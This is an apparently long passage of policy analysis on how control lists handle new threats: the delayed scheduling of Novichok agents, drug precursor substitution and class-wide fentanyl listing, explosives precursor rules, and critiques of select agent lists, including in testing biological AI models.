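| Joint proposal | 16 October 2018 | Almost 20 months |

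Revision lag is best measured from the book's publication, because the book made the class public. Of the roughly eleven years from publication until the change took effect, more than nine passed before anyone made a proposal. The decision then took 13 months, and the change took effect a little over six months after adoption. Without Russia's objection, the joint proposal would have become final in April 2019 and could have taken effect that October, about eight months sooner.

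After the treaty date, governments still had to adjust their own laws. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) published the US rule reflecting the additions on 7 January 2021, seven months after that date.

Export controls changed faster than the treaty. Millett and Rutten mention that the Australia Group added Novichok precursors in February 2020. That was less than three months after the Conference's decision and four months before the treaty change took effect. The group's members had that decision to follow, so the addition wasn't an independent response to the risk. The two measures also complement each other, since the new treaty entries cover the agents and the Australia Group's addition restricts exports of chemicals used to make them.

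The delay between adopting the new entries and applying them may have mattered for one site. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish a research centre at Shikhany, where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichok programme had begun. Governments did not have to declare facilities that they had dismantled before the new entries applied. Costanzi and Koblentz pointed out that Russia would therefore not have to declare the centre if it finished the demolition by June 2020. The official reason for the demolition was that Russia had finished destroying its declared stockpile.

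### Does listing an agent spread knowledge of it?

The fear that kept the class off the original schedules had some basis. Before 2018, a reader of the open literature couldn't tell which of the conflicting accounts was right, and the proposals helped to settle that. *Controlling Novichoks after Salisbury* (2019), an earlier article by Costanzi and Koblentz, lists as one of the proposals' benefits that they placed the Salisbury agent in one of the families Mirzayanov had described. The negotiators of the 1990s had wanted to avoid this kind of clarification.

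Consulting industry can also disclose information, because a government can't easily ask companies how a listing would affect them without telling them what it would cover. The OPCW did not publish the details of Russia's proposal, but the US Commerce Department made the contents public in August 2019 when it asked companies about the effects of the new entries.

Official documents were worded to limit what they revealed. Kelle notes that the OPCW generally avoided the word "Novichok", and the amended schedule does not use it, although diplomats made the connection to Novichoks in their speeches. A broad entry also reveals less than one that names a specific chemical, because it doesn't single out the chemical that worries governments most. But an entry has to be specific enough for a government to know what to declare, so some disclosure is unavoidable.

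Secrecy also hindered defenders. Laboratories need reference data to identify an agent in a sample, and doctors need to know how to treat people exposed to it. After the listing, the OPCW added data on the new chemicals to the database its inspectors and laboratories use, as its scientific advisers had recommended. Researchers have also published work on detecting exposure and on decontamination.

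The argument for silence was therefore much stronger in 1993 than after 2009. After Mirzayanov published his account, leaving the class off the schedules withheld little more than official confirmation and kept the agents outside the strictest inspections. Neither Kelle nor Costanzi and Koblentz report that the listing helped anyone acquire such a weapon, though such help would be hard to detect.

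### Unlisted poisons after 2020

In August 2020, less than three months after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent. The OPCW found that it was related to the newly listed chemicals but that no schedule covered it, even though the new entries included a class with billions of possible members. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete and recommends that OPCW members reaffirm the general purpose criterion.

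That criterion was enough to make the attack illegal, but it did not produce an explanation. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members formally questioned Russia, which replied with a long set of documents that, in Kelle's assessment, did not address the questions. Members could have asked for a challenge inspection, but Kelle doubts it would have established who was responsible and is certain it would have divided them further.

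Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. On 14 February 2026, five European governments announced that laboratory analysis had found a natural toxin in samples from his body, and that poisoning was highly likely to have killed him (Government of Sweden, *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands*, 2026). They also reported Russia to the OPCW for breaching the treaty, according to the US public radio station WYSU (2026).

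Russia called the allegations absurd. According to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*, it also argued that the toxin falls outside the Convention, so the OPCW cannot consider the case. This is hard to reconcile with the treaty's definition, which covers any toxic chemical used to harm people. A catch-all clause avoids the gaps in a list, but a government accused of breaking it can still dispute what it covers.

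The schedules do not appear to have changed again since June 2020. When the Conference met in November 2026, states were still arguing over weapons from the Second World War. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that China used the meeting to press Japan over the chemical weapons it had abandoned on Chinese territory, and that Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying them.

### What the OPCW's advisers say about AI

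In 2018 the Scientific Advisory Board recommended considering whether new nerve agents warranted changes to the schedules. Its advice on AI has been more cautious about such changes. At the Board's suggestion, the Director-General set up a temporary working group on AI, which began a one-year mandate on 1 January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The group's 15 members came from the Board, universities and industry.

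The group's findings appeared in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026). The group found that AI was already changing the parts of chemistry most relevant to the treaty. AI tools could help the OPCW anticipate threats that "may not be explicitly captured by existing schedules", but could also reduce the time and expertise needed to design a toxic chemical. Authorities have traditionally monitored purchases of chemicals and equipment, but these show only part of what customers are doing when they can operate automated laboratories remotely.

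None of the group's 16 recommendations would change the schedules. Several concern the people who make and use the tools. The group wants the OPCW to keep a list of companies that sell AI software for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to products that anyone can use without verification. It also recommends working with AI developers and drawing up indicators of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries, which can raise suspicion even when the chemical is not on any list.

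The group's silence on the schedules is only weak evidence that it thought them adequate. Its terms of reference covered capabilities, signs of misuse and existing safeguards, but not whether the lists needed revision. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (Hotchkiss and Mousannif, 2026), a presentation on the report, described the assessment as purely scientific and technical and left political considerations to the Director-General and the member states. The group also acknowledged that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

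The group did, however, suggest that the OPCW explore using AI to search systematically for future chemical threats, including those that current controls would miss. This might shorten the wait for someone to propose a listing, which was the longest part of the Novichok delay. But if the OPCW found a dangerous new class this way, its members would again have to decide whether to list it and thereby publicise it, this time possibly before any attacker knew it existed.

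## How do regulators respond when traffickers switch to unlisted chemicals?

When drug traffickers switch to chemicals that aren't on a control list, regulators try to keep up by listing the substitutes faster, issuing temporary emergency orders and controlling whole families of substances at once. Some also ask suppliers to watch for misuse of unlisted chemicals. The broader measures are harder to evade, but they cover more substances that may be harmless. The United States put a whole family of fentanyl-related substances under emergency control in 2018, but Congress did not make the listing permanent until 2025.

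### How the UN lists a precursor

The 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking controls precursors through two lists. Table I contains mainly chemicals that end up as part of a drug, and Table II mainly solvents, acids and other common industrial chemicals. Together they held 51 chemicals at the end of 2024, according to *Precursors, chemicals and equipment frequently used in the illicit manufacture* (2025), a report by the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB). The INCB's 13 independent experts monitor how governments carry out the drug treaties.

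The convention's 191 member states must monitor trade in these chemicals and report their seizures to INCB every year. A government can also ask exporting countries to notify it before they ship precursors to its territory, which gives it a chance to stop suspicious deliveries. By November 2024, 122 governments had asked for these notices.

Article 12 of the convention sets out how to add a chemical:

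1. A member government or INCB notifies the UN Secretary-General that a chemical may need control, and the Secretary-General asks all governments for comments.
2. INCB assesses whether drug makers use the chemical frequently, and whether the resulting drugs cause problems serious enough to justify international action. It also has to consider the chemical's legitimate uses and how easily industry and drug makers could each switch to something else.
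3. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of 53 governments, decides by a two-thirds majority.
4. The decision takes effect 180 days after the Secretary-General communicates it to governments, unless a member asks for a review.

No single government can block a listing, but the requirement of frequent use still delays control, because INCB needs evidence that traffickers have already adopted a chemical before it can recommend controlling it. The 1988 Convention directs INCB to consider substitution but gives it no way to list a substitute in advance.

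### The evidence for substitution

INCB defines a designer precursor as a close relative of a controlled precursor, made specially to get round the controls. Such a chemical usually has no recognised legitimate use. INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025), a presentation to the chemical industry, shows 28 chemicals added to the tables since 2014 and marks 22 as designer precursors. Drug makers would have had little reason to order most of these chemicals if governments had not already controlled other precursors.

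INCB also runs a platform where national authorities share reports of incidents involving precursors and equipment. Between November 2023 and November 2024, they reported more than 500 incidents involving 147 chemicals, only 18 of which were on the tables. These figures are for the number of different chemicals, not their weight, so listed chemicals may still make up much of the illegal trade. But the quantities of unlisted chemicals are also large. Chinese police seized 27.7 tonnes of unlisted precursors between the start of 2025 and May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China warns against diversion of two chemicals for narcotics production* (2026).

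The substitutes that traffickers adopt after a chemical is listed are well documented. Seizures of the listed chemical are usually said to fall, and seizures of a substitute then to rise, but the fall is hard to measure. INCB warns that seizure figures reflect how active police and customs officers are, and only 81 governments sent their 2023 data by the deadline. A listing also gives customs officers clearer grounds to seize a chemical, so recorded seizures could rise for a time even as traffickers abandon it.

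The EU told the Commission on Narcotic Drugs in March 2026 that action against the precursors of amphetamine-type stimulants had thwarted criminals, who took two years to find alternatives. This comes from CND Blog's *Plenary* (2026), unofficial notes from the meeting that record no data behind the estimate. If the estimate is about right, listing a chemical delays traffickers by roughly two years, and regulators stay ahead only if they list the next substitute within that time.

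### Listing faster

In 2022 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs passed Resolution 65/3, which encourages governments to control closely related precursors together. INCB acted on it in its next recommendations, which the UN Information Service described as anticipating drug makers who replace a controlled chemical with a close relative.

The Commission accepted the recommendations on 19 March 2024 and added 18 chemicals to Table I. Two were fentanyl precursors. The other 16 were two groups of designer precursors for amphetamine-type stimulants and had no known legitimate use. The tables had gained only ten chemicals in the previous ten years.

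The Commission controlled the two groups together by naming individual members, which made the list of additions longer than usual. The official record, United Nations (2024), contains separate decisions on individual substances. China went further and wrote entries that cover each whole group, including members the UN tables don't name. Canada extended an existing entry to all of one precursor's derivatives and analogues. INCB wants more governments to do the same.

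The listing took effect on 3 December 2024, more than eight months after the Commission's vote. The 180 days run from the Secretary-General's notice, so he must have sent it around 6 June, eleven weeks after the vote. The EU's own controls on the two groups had started three days earlier. Some other countries take longer than the treaty allows for. Argentina added three fentanyl precursors to its national list a year after they came under international control in November 2022.

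In March 2025 governments used INCB's notification system to stop three tonnes of a fentanyl precursor that had been on Table I for only three months. UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026) estimates that the shipment could have yielded between 1.4 and 3.3 tonnes of fentanyl. Before the listing, the treaty would not have required anyone to announce the shipment. The case shows that listing a chemical can stop a particular delivery, but not whether the buyers found another source.

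The EU has also been adding chemicals by name. Its drugs agency carried out its first assessments of precursors in 2025, and the European Commission then added nine chemicals to the EU list. The controls took effect on 18 September 2026, after a four-month transition period for industry (EUDA, 2026). At least eight months passed between the assessments and the controls. That is well within the two years that the EU thinks traffickers needed last time, but it excludes the time before the assessments, when traffickers were already using the chemicals.

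### Emergency orders

US drug law has a faster procedure for drugs themselves. The Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules, and the strictest, Schedule I, is for those with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) normally needs a scientific and medical evaluation from the health department before adding a drug. Since 1984 it has been able to skip that evaluation when it finds an imminent hazard to public safety. It must give 30 days' notice, and the temporary listing lasts two years, which can be extended by one year while officials prepare a permanent listing.

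The DEA used this power against one fentanyl variant after another in the 2010s, but new variants kept appearing. Chemists can alter the fentanyl molecule in many ways, so the agency fell behind even with a procedure that takes only weeks. In February 2018 it issued an emergency order covering the whole family, which the law calls fentanyl-related substances.

The emergency order was meant to last two or three years. It would have expired after two, but Congress repeatedly extended it by statute. U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), known as the HALT Fentanyl Act, made the listing permanent on 16 July 2025. By then the family had been under temporary control for almost seven and a half years, since 2018, according to Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025).

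The rule applied to traffickers early, from February 2018, but deciding whether to keep it took longer. Congress had to return to that question each time an extension was about to run out. If it had missed a deadline, every chemical in the family without its own entry would have dropped off the list on the same day.

### What the class-wide listing changed

The HALT Fentanyl Act defines fentanyl-related substances by chemical structure. A substance that fits the definition is in Schedule I even if no one has ever made it or tested its effects, unless officials exempt it or another entry already covers it.

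Under a 1986 law, prosecutors could already treat an unlisted drug as a Schedule I drug if it was "substantially similar" to one, but they had to prove the similarity in court. Expert witnesses could disagree, and a jury's verdict on one substance did not settle the next case. With a class-wide listing, a chemist only has to show that the substance fits the definition.

Congress asked its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, to study the temporary order. The office reported in 2021 that law enforcement had encountered far fewer fentanyl-related substances after the order than before. That drop would be expected if the order removed the advantage of inventing new variants. But China controlled the same family of substances in May 2019, which may have cut off much of the supply, so it isn't possible to tell from the figures how much of the drop was due to the order.

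Deaths from synthetic opioids continued to rise in the years after the order, mostly because of fentanyl itself. Fentanyl had been controlled for decades, so the new rule gave traffickers no additional reason to avoid it. The class-wide listing seems to have discouraged new variants, as intended, while the much larger trade in fentanyl continued. The UN Information Service reports that synthetic drug overdoses in the United States have more recently fallen by 27%, but considers it too early to say whether the fall will last.

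Critics object mainly that the HALT Fentanyl Act covers too many substances. Filter's *Trump Signs HALT Fentanyl Act Into Law* points out that some fentanyl-related substances are more potent than fentanyl and others less, although supporters of the act often describe them as more dangerous. Some may have no opioid effect, and a few might block the effects of opioids and so be useful as antidotes. Defence lawyers and civil rights groups argue that people could go to prison over a harmless substance. The act imposes a mandatory minimum sentence of ten years for trafficking above a set quantity.

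Harmless members of a banned class are probably rare on the street, since dealers have no reason to sell a drug that doesn't work. The objection therefore probably applies to few cases, but in those cases the defendant can no longer win by showing that the substance is inactive.

Researchers have a stronger complaint, because they have reasons to study weak or inactive members of the family. Anyone who works with a Schedule I substance needs a special federal registration and must follow strict storage rules. Scientists warned that this would discourage the tests that could show which substances are harmless. Ropes & Gray's *HALT Fentanyl Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes provisions in the act that partly address this complaint by streamlining research with any Schedule I substance, including those outside the fentanyl family.

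In 2021 the Biden administration also proposed a permanent class-wide listing, but with a quicker way to remove substances that turned out to be harmless, and without mandatory minimum sentences for most offences involving the class. Congress included neither provision in the 2025 act. Both would have reduced the harm from listing too many substances while still covering new variants.

Fentanyl variants differ in how dangerous they are, as do the haemorrhagic fever viruses that CDC refused to list as a group. But hardly any fentanyl variants had legitimate users when the DEA listed them, whereas many laboratories study viruses.

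Other governments have moved to class-wide listings. Xinhua reports that China now controls three entire families of drugs, including nitazenes, a group of synthetic opioids structurally unrelated to fentanyl. Britain also has a class-wide listing for nitazenes, which its delegation described to the UN as a way to stay ahead of new variants. The need for a separate nitazene listing shows that this method stops substitution only within a family, so traffickers can respond by moving to another.

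### Rules for chemicals that no list names

Some countries have laws that don't depend on chemical structure. According to CND Blog, Singapore in 2024 began controlling new drugs by their capacity to produce a psychoactive effect, and Britain can prosecute the supply of psychoactive substances that no schedule covers. These laws resemble function-based rules in biology. They work for finished drugs but are of little use against precursors, which often have no psychoactive effect and differ from other industrial chemicals mainly in the buyer's intended use.

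Regulators have to rely on suppliers of unlisted precursors to notice suspicious customers. Under Article 13 of the 1988 convention, governments are to take whatever measures they consider appropriate against trade in materials and equipment for making drugs. INCB keeps a surveillance list of unlisted chemicals that drug makers are known to use, with descriptions broad enough to include common derivatives. Companies can consult their national authorities about the list, but it is not binding.

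INCB has also run a voluntary notification system for unlisted chemicals since 2022. INCB says authorities in 80 countries and territories were using it by July 2025. The system tracked just over 700 shipments in 2024, compared with nearly 28,000 in the mandatory system for listed chemicals. At the March 2026 meeting, the United States complained that the international system was inadequate because it was voluntary.

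China relies partly on warnings. Its drug control office told companies in September 2026 to keep two chemicals out of the drug trade, after a warning about eight others in May and earlier ones in 2019, 2023 and 2025. Warnings are quicker to issue than a formal listing and don't prevent legitimate sales. They still name particular chemicals, because a supplier told only that customers may have bad intentions wouldn't know which orders to examine. A duty that covers all chemicals tends to need a list in practice, much as the general purpose criterion works alongside the chemical weapons schedules.

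Since December 2025, the EU has been considering the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would replace the two existing EU regulations on drug precursors with one. The Commission considers the current rules too weak, because they place no binding duties on companies that trade in unlisted chemicals, and too burdensome, because legitimate traders have to work with four categories of listed ones.

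The proposal would ban certain designer precursors, speed up controls on emerging substances and require authorities to report significant seizures in real time, according to eucrim's *Fight against Drugs*. A ban should cost industry little, since the Commission defines these chemicals as having no known legitimate use outside research and innovation. That exception matters because researchers may yet find a use for a chemical that has none today. Parliament was still considering the proposal in June 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

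### Two lists for explosives

Governments face the same problem with chemicals that bomb-makers can buy or steal. The EU and the United States have responded with very different kinds of lists.

The EU's 2019 regulation on explosives precursors, which has applied since February 2021, focuses on sales. Its first annex lists chemicals that members of the public may not buy above certain concentrations without a licence, and its second lists chemicals that anyone may buy. Sellers must report suspicious transactions involving chemicals on either list within 24 hours.

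The procedure for changing the annexes depends on how much a change would restrict buyers. The European Commission can lower a concentration limit in the first annex or add a chemical to the second without new legislation, and it has an urgent procedure for both. Adding a chemical to the first annex requires a law passed by Parliament and the Council. In the meantime, a member state may restrict an unlisted chemical on its own territory if it has reasonable grounds to think someone could use it to make explosives. This lets one country act on a new threat at once, but it also means that rules differ across the EU.

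The US list of 2007 focused on stored chemicals. It was part of the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme and covered more than 300 chemicals, including toxic and flammable ones that an attacker might release on site. A facility that held more than a set amount of any of them had to report it to the Department of Homeland Security. If the department judged the site high-risk, the owner had to adopt a security plan and accept inspections. Officials could change the list by ordinary rulemaking, but Congress had set an expiry date for the programme itself.

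CFATS expired on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but an objection in the Senate blocked the bill two days before the deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). The Senate then left for its summer recess. Four months later Murray, who was in charge of chemical security at the agency that had run CFATS, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the country had no regulatory programme for chemical security for the first time in 15 years.

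The lapse had nothing to do with the listed chemicals or any expert disagreement about them. Industry associations, police organisations and congressional leaders of both parties have supported bringing the programme back, and the trade news service 3E describes an attempt to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress does not appear to have restored it. All the chemicals stayed on the list after the programme expired, but facilities no longer had to report them.

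## Why do synthetic biologists object to lists of organisms?

Synthetic biologists design and modify organisms gene by gene. They can take genes from many species or order them from a company, so they object that a list of species names poorly describes what is dangerous in their field. A US advisory board made this argument officially in 2006, and expert committees have since repeated it with varying force. Most critics would still keep the lists, because names work well for tracking whole organisms and for prosecuting people who hold them illegally.

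### The criticism since 2006

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, or NSABB (2006), advises the US government on research that someone could misuse. On 25 October 2006 it unanimously backed a report on synthetic DNA and select agents. The National Research Council later summarised the report's three main concerns:

- Companies could make the genomes of more and more organisms from scratch, so a person would no longer need a sample to obtain a pathogen.
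- Natural variation and genetic modification blurred the boundaries of any list of names.
- Synthetic biology might produce entirely new pathogens, by accident or on purpose.

The board wanted experts to consider replacing the list with a system based on what genetic material does, such as whether it makes an organism more harmful. It also doubted the obvious alternative to names, which is to define an agent by the similarity of its DNA sequence. It recommended repealing a criminal law because scientists could not yet define an agent meaningfully by sequence similarity alone.

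The National Institutes of Health asked the National Research Council which scientific advances such a system would need. In 2010 the Council's committee answered that nobody could reliably predict danger from a DNA sequence. It defended the list and proposed ways to make it more precise.

A later National Academies committee, working for the Defense Department, was more critical. *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), its report, concluded that list-based strategies "will be insufficient" for managing the risks of synthetic biology. "You can't simply rely on list-based methods," committee member Patrick Boyle said in Axios' *Top threats from weaponized organisms* (2018). The committee called overreliance on the select agent list a "systemic weakness" because officials also use it to decide which detection tests, vaccines and treatments to develop, so the country may lack defences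 against agents that aren't on it.

Millett and colleagues renewed the criticism in 2023. One of them was the head of biosecurity at a DNA synthesis company, which has to check its customers' orders against lists of organisms.

### A name is a poor guide to function

*The Case for Limiting 'Sequences of Concern'* (2025) explains that early work on biological threats concentrated on species because laboratories could identify a microbe's species with biochemical tests. Regulators therefore had a practical reason to use names, but this approach assumes that an organism's name indicates what it does.

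Even in nature, a species name does not reliably show whether an organism is dangerous. Many species have both harmful and harmless members, and some strains of *Bacillus cereus* cause a disease like anthrax. Genetic engineering adds to the problem because a gene may keep its function when a scientist moves it into another organism, and that organism's name does not indicate the addition. The 2010 committee also pointed out that worrying genes can come from anywhere in biology, not only from microbes.

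But individual genes can also be an unreliable sign of danger. Millett and colleagues cite a finding that nearly 70% of the virulence factors in disease-causing bacteria (the features that help them cause disease) also occur in harmless organisms. A rule that controlled every such gene would cover much of ordinary biology.

In *Committee Findings and Conclusions*, the final chapter of its report for the National Academies, the 2010 committee explained why prediction is so hard. Predicting what a single protein does is easiest. It is harder to predict how several proteins work together, harder still to predict how a whole organism behaves in a controlled environment, and hardest to predict how organisms interact in nature. Disease and contagion are in the hardest group because they depend on the host and the surroundings as well as the pathogen. The committee concluded that experience with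 an agent was the only reliable guide to its danger. It thought prediction good enough for regulation might be decades away, and possibly more than a century.

The committee's second reason was that officials also consider public perception, economic damage, intelligence reports and the availability of treatments when they list an agent. An organism's DNA doesn't contain this information, so even a perfect prediction of the organism's behaviour would not determine whether it belongs on the list.

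The committee did think that scientists could classify sequences, which means comparing a new sequence with known ones and deciding which group it belongs to, without predicting what it will do. An agent's name doesn't specify how much of its genome has to be present before the rules apply, or how similar a sequence has to be to the original. Classification could settle both questions. The committee also described a "yellow flag" system for suspicious sequences that the regulations didn't cover. A flag would prompt questions to the customer, for instance, but would not restrict access. The committee recommended neither system because it had not studied the costs.

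### Chimeras fit no species

A chimera combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists routinely make chimeric viruses for vaccines, gene therapy and cancer treatment, and some variants could cause disease. When a list names organisms individually, it can be unclear whether the list covers a chimera of two of them.

Under US guidance, certain chimeras containing genes from both listed and unlisted viruses "require careful review". Millett and colleagues read this as an admission that chimeras don't fit taxonomic classification. They note that the select agent rules may not cover some chimeras that contain genes from a listed agent.

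Regulators can list a chimera by describing it, as CDC did in 2021 with hybrids of the two SARS viruses, but they have to think of the combination first. The 66 agents and toxins that remained on the list in 2012 could form 2,145 pairs, not counting combinations with unlisted organisms. Most of these pairs would make no biological sense, but someone would have to work out which ones did.

In 2010 the committee considered chimeras beyond the scope of the regulations. It argued that making a dangerous one would be extraordinarily difficult and would require a large laboratory and a testing programme that already violated the Biological Weapons Convention. This argument is reasonable for deliberate weapons programmes but doesn't cover accidents. Millett and colleagues mention a laboratory worker who caught HIV during routine experiments with viruses that were supposed to be non-infectious. The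 case report's explanation, which is speculative, is that an accidental hybrid was responsible. If so, a rule based on function might not have helped either, because nobody expected the hybrid to form.

### Too narrow and too broad at once

Millett and colleagues imagine a list entry for all "influenza A viruses", which would cover both strains that could cause a pandemic and strains that spread poorly. A regulator who named only the worst strains might miss a relative that is just as dangerous. A single entry can even be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, if the group it names includes harmless members and leaves out a dangerous relative.

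This objection is correct, but it applies to any rule that uses a proxy for danger, and better drafting can reduce the problem. Millett and colleagues suggest that regulators:

- publish the purpose of a list and the criteria for each entry;
- state whether the list is exhaustive or only gives examples;
- commit to adding organisms that are functionally equivalent to those already listed;
- decide in advance what evidence will trigger an update.

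A rule on functional equivalence could have shortened the argument over *Bacillus cereus*, although somebody would still have had to start the process. Millett and colleagues would apply the rule only to whole organisms, because it is often impossible to show that a particular gene causes the danger. They also warn that officially explaining why an organism qualifies could publicise a new threat. The governments that kept the Novichok agents off the chemical schedules had a similar fear.

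### Ordering DNA instead of stealing a sample

Control lists for pathogens mostly work by denying access. According to the National Academies, the select agent rules are based on the assumption that most people with bad intentions would take the simplest route and steal a pathogen from a laboratory. If they can have its genome made instead, locks and background checks at registered laboratories provide less protection.

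These controls were never complete, because many listed agents also occur in nature, in hospitals and in infected animals. The 2010 committee accepted that the regulations could make acquiring an agent harder but not impossible. It also thought that re-creating one from synthetic DNA took great skill and expense. By 2018 the National Academies ranked re-creating known viruses among the three uses of synthetic biology that warranted the most concern.

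However, this objection weakens the case for physically securing samples more than the case for keeping a list. The select agent rules cover some complete synthetic genomes as well as living samples. A DNA company that wants to refuse dangerous orders also has to know which genomes to look for, and it can start with a list of known agents.

Control lists were written for people who handle organisms, but a DNA synthesis company sees only the sequence a customer orders. Millett and colleagues report that even the most qualified companies struggle to tell whether an order matches something on a list. The public databases they can check it against are also unreliable, because researchers upload and label many of the entries themselves. A harmless gene that someone once studied alongside a piece of a dangerous virus may be labeled with the virus's name.

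### Proteins with no natural parent

Scientists can now use computers to design proteins that don't exist in any organism. Such a protein doesn't belong to any species, so a taxonomic list has no name for it.

In 2010 this hardly mattered. The committee knew of only a "first few modest successes" in designing single proteins, and dismissed an entirely new synthetic bioweapon as implausible. It reasoned that a designer who can't predict what a sequence will do can't know whether a new one will work.

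By 2023, software had predicted the structures of more than 600 million proteins, and Millett and colleagues wrote that prediction and design were advancing faster than anticipated. They expected the new tools to end the "previously reliable assumption" that a protein's origin indicates its function. The committee's estimate of decades or a century therefore looks far too long for single proteins, though they were the easiest of the committee's four levels.

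This objection has probably gained the most strength since 2010. One of the best arguments for lists is that the committee could ignore new pathogens because nobody could design them, and that argument weakens as design improves. But if design and prediction do advance together, regulators will also get better at judging a sequence by its function, as the NSABB originally wanted.

The committee also warned that software that accurately predicts which sequences are harmful can help someone design them. It therefore opposed any research programme set up solely to predict the traits of select agents, and preferred to wait for progress in general biology. Millett and colleagues have the same worry about screening tools, but want regulators to develop them anyway.

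### What falls outside the list

Some critics argue that lists can make the public less safe. In the subtitle of their 2010 article *Microbial threat lists*, Casadevall and Relman asked whether lists were "obstacles in the quest for biosecurity". *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* takes up their argument that strict rules may hinder research on the listed agents while everyone neglects the unlisted ones. It compares this to searching under a lamppost because the light is good there. But it acknowledges that restricting access to the listed agents increases security.

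The best figure for how much a list can miss comes from research oversight. In 2012 the US government introduced a policy for dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate research that someone could easily misuse. It applied only to certain types of experiment with 15 listed agents. Millett and colleagues compared this scope with a 2009 survey of life scientists. The policy would have missed more than two-thirds of the respondents who said their work had dual-use potential.

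That large share shows that a short list of agents was a poor way to find the researchers who themselves saw a risk in their work. It doesn't measure how much danger the policy missed, because the scientists judged their own work and "potential" can mean anything from a remote possibility to an obvious hazard. The policy was also meant to cover only the most worrying research, so it should have excluded many of these scientists. It had two filters, the agents and the types of experiment, and the figure doesn't show how many scientists each one excluded.

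The claim that lists lead people to neglect unlisted agents is harder to show. Critics would need evidence that officials or scientists paid less attention to a threat because it was not on a list, but they mostly argue that this is plausible. The 2018 committee's observation about tests and treatments comes closest to such evidence, because it describes decisions that officials base on the list.

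### What lists do well

In 1995 an alleged white supremacist illegally obtained three vials of inactivated plague bacteria. According to the National Research Council, prosecutors charged him with mail fraud because possessing the bacteria was not a crime. The United States already had a law against biological weapons, but whether it applied depended on why someone had the agent. Congress responded in 1996 by ordering health officials to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer.

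After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the controls to possession and use. It also barred certain people from having select agents, including fugitives and anyone convicted of a serious crime. Such a ban needs a list, since it would be absurd to bar people from all microbes. At the same time, Congress made it an offence to possess any biological agent without a peaceful justification, so US law now combines a list with a catch-all clause.

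The strongest argument for naming agents is that people should be able to find out beforehand what the select agent rules cover, since breaking them can lead to up to ten years in prison. A scientist can look up a name, but might not know that a panel of experts would later consider an organism too dangerous. The 2010 committee also pointed out that a prediction from sequence gives a probability, which is enough for deciding whether to ask a customer more questions. A criminal statute needs a definite answer, which US prosecutors didn't have when they had to prove that an unlisted drug was "substantially similar" to a listed one.

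A list provides this certainty only if its entries have clear limits, and the committee found that entries on the select agent list often didn't. It considered unclear limits inappropriate for rules with such serious consequences. The argument from criminal law therefore supports a more precise list than the one the committee defended.

Lists also make it possible to track organisms. When one registered laboratory sends a select agent to another, it keeps its name and legal status, so the recipient doesn't have to work out again whether the rules apply. The committee called this a "chain of custody". In September 2009 the programme had 388 registered institutions, few enough for officials to inspect.

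Counting vials can miss a theft because microbes multiply. Someone can take a little from a vial and grow more, and the laboratory will still find no vials missing. Another National Research Council report, from 2009, therefore advised against counting vials, on the grounds that it gave a false sense of security, and recommended recording who has access to the agents. But a laboratory still needs the list of names to know which materials to keep records on.

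The committee's broadest defence was that lists focus on the more likely threat. It called the regulations "appropriately backwards-looking" because known agents have already proved dangerous and are the easiest for an attacker to use. It expected new pathogens to appear first in nature, or by accident in legitimate research, and officials could then add them to the list.

The 2018 ranking partly supports this view. Two of the three top concerns, re-creating known viruses and making existing bacteria more dangerous, start with known organisms. The National Academies committee put the creation of entirely new pathogens in a lower category, yet it criticised lists partly because synthetic biology makes such pathogens possible. The ranking doesn't fully justify relying on lists, however, because a known organism isn't necessarily a listed one, and a modified bacterium may be far more dangerous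 than the unmodified species.

The 2010 committee argued that slow listing can protect research. Its example was the decision not to list the SARS virus in early 2004, which it said helped scientists contain the epidemic through international collaboration. The example is weak because the epidemic was already over by 2004, but the later dispute over listing the virus showed that the concern about research was real.

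### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Critics and defenders of lists disagree less than their language suggests. Casadevall and Relman accept that the select agent list was intended to restrict access and provide a legal basis for prosecution. Millett and colleagues want regulators to decide first what a rule is for, then which biological functions it should control, and only then whether a list of species is the right tool. A list is usually the right tool for controlling possession of a whole pathogen, but they think other tools may be better for DNA orders and research proposals.

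Recent authors have mostly kept to this division. In 2025, Wells and colleagues proposed reforming the select agent list, not abolishing it. *The Case for Limiting ‘Sequences of Concern’*, from the same year, reports that many people involved in DNA screening accept that it has to move beyond taxonomic lists. Disagreement in that field is increasingly about what should replace those lists.

More recently, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, argued that lists are unsuitable for testing AI models. They recommend testing for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to make a pathogen more transmissible, starting with those that could lead to a pandemic. Such tests would apply to any pathogen, instead of checking whether a model will help with each one on a list. The authors admit that lists draw clear lines and make rules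 easy to follow, but think that they adapt poorly to new technology and can create a false sense of security.

Pannu and colleagues rely largely on older criticism of lists, including a National Academies panel's warning about "the limitations inherent in any agent-specific threat list". They don't compare the two kinds of test on actual models, so how much a list-based test would miss remains a matter of judgement. The case against lists seems stronger for AI models than for laboratories, because there are no physical samples to track and the evaluator is trying to anticipate new risks. Pannu and colleagues still consider lists useful for law enforcement and export controls.

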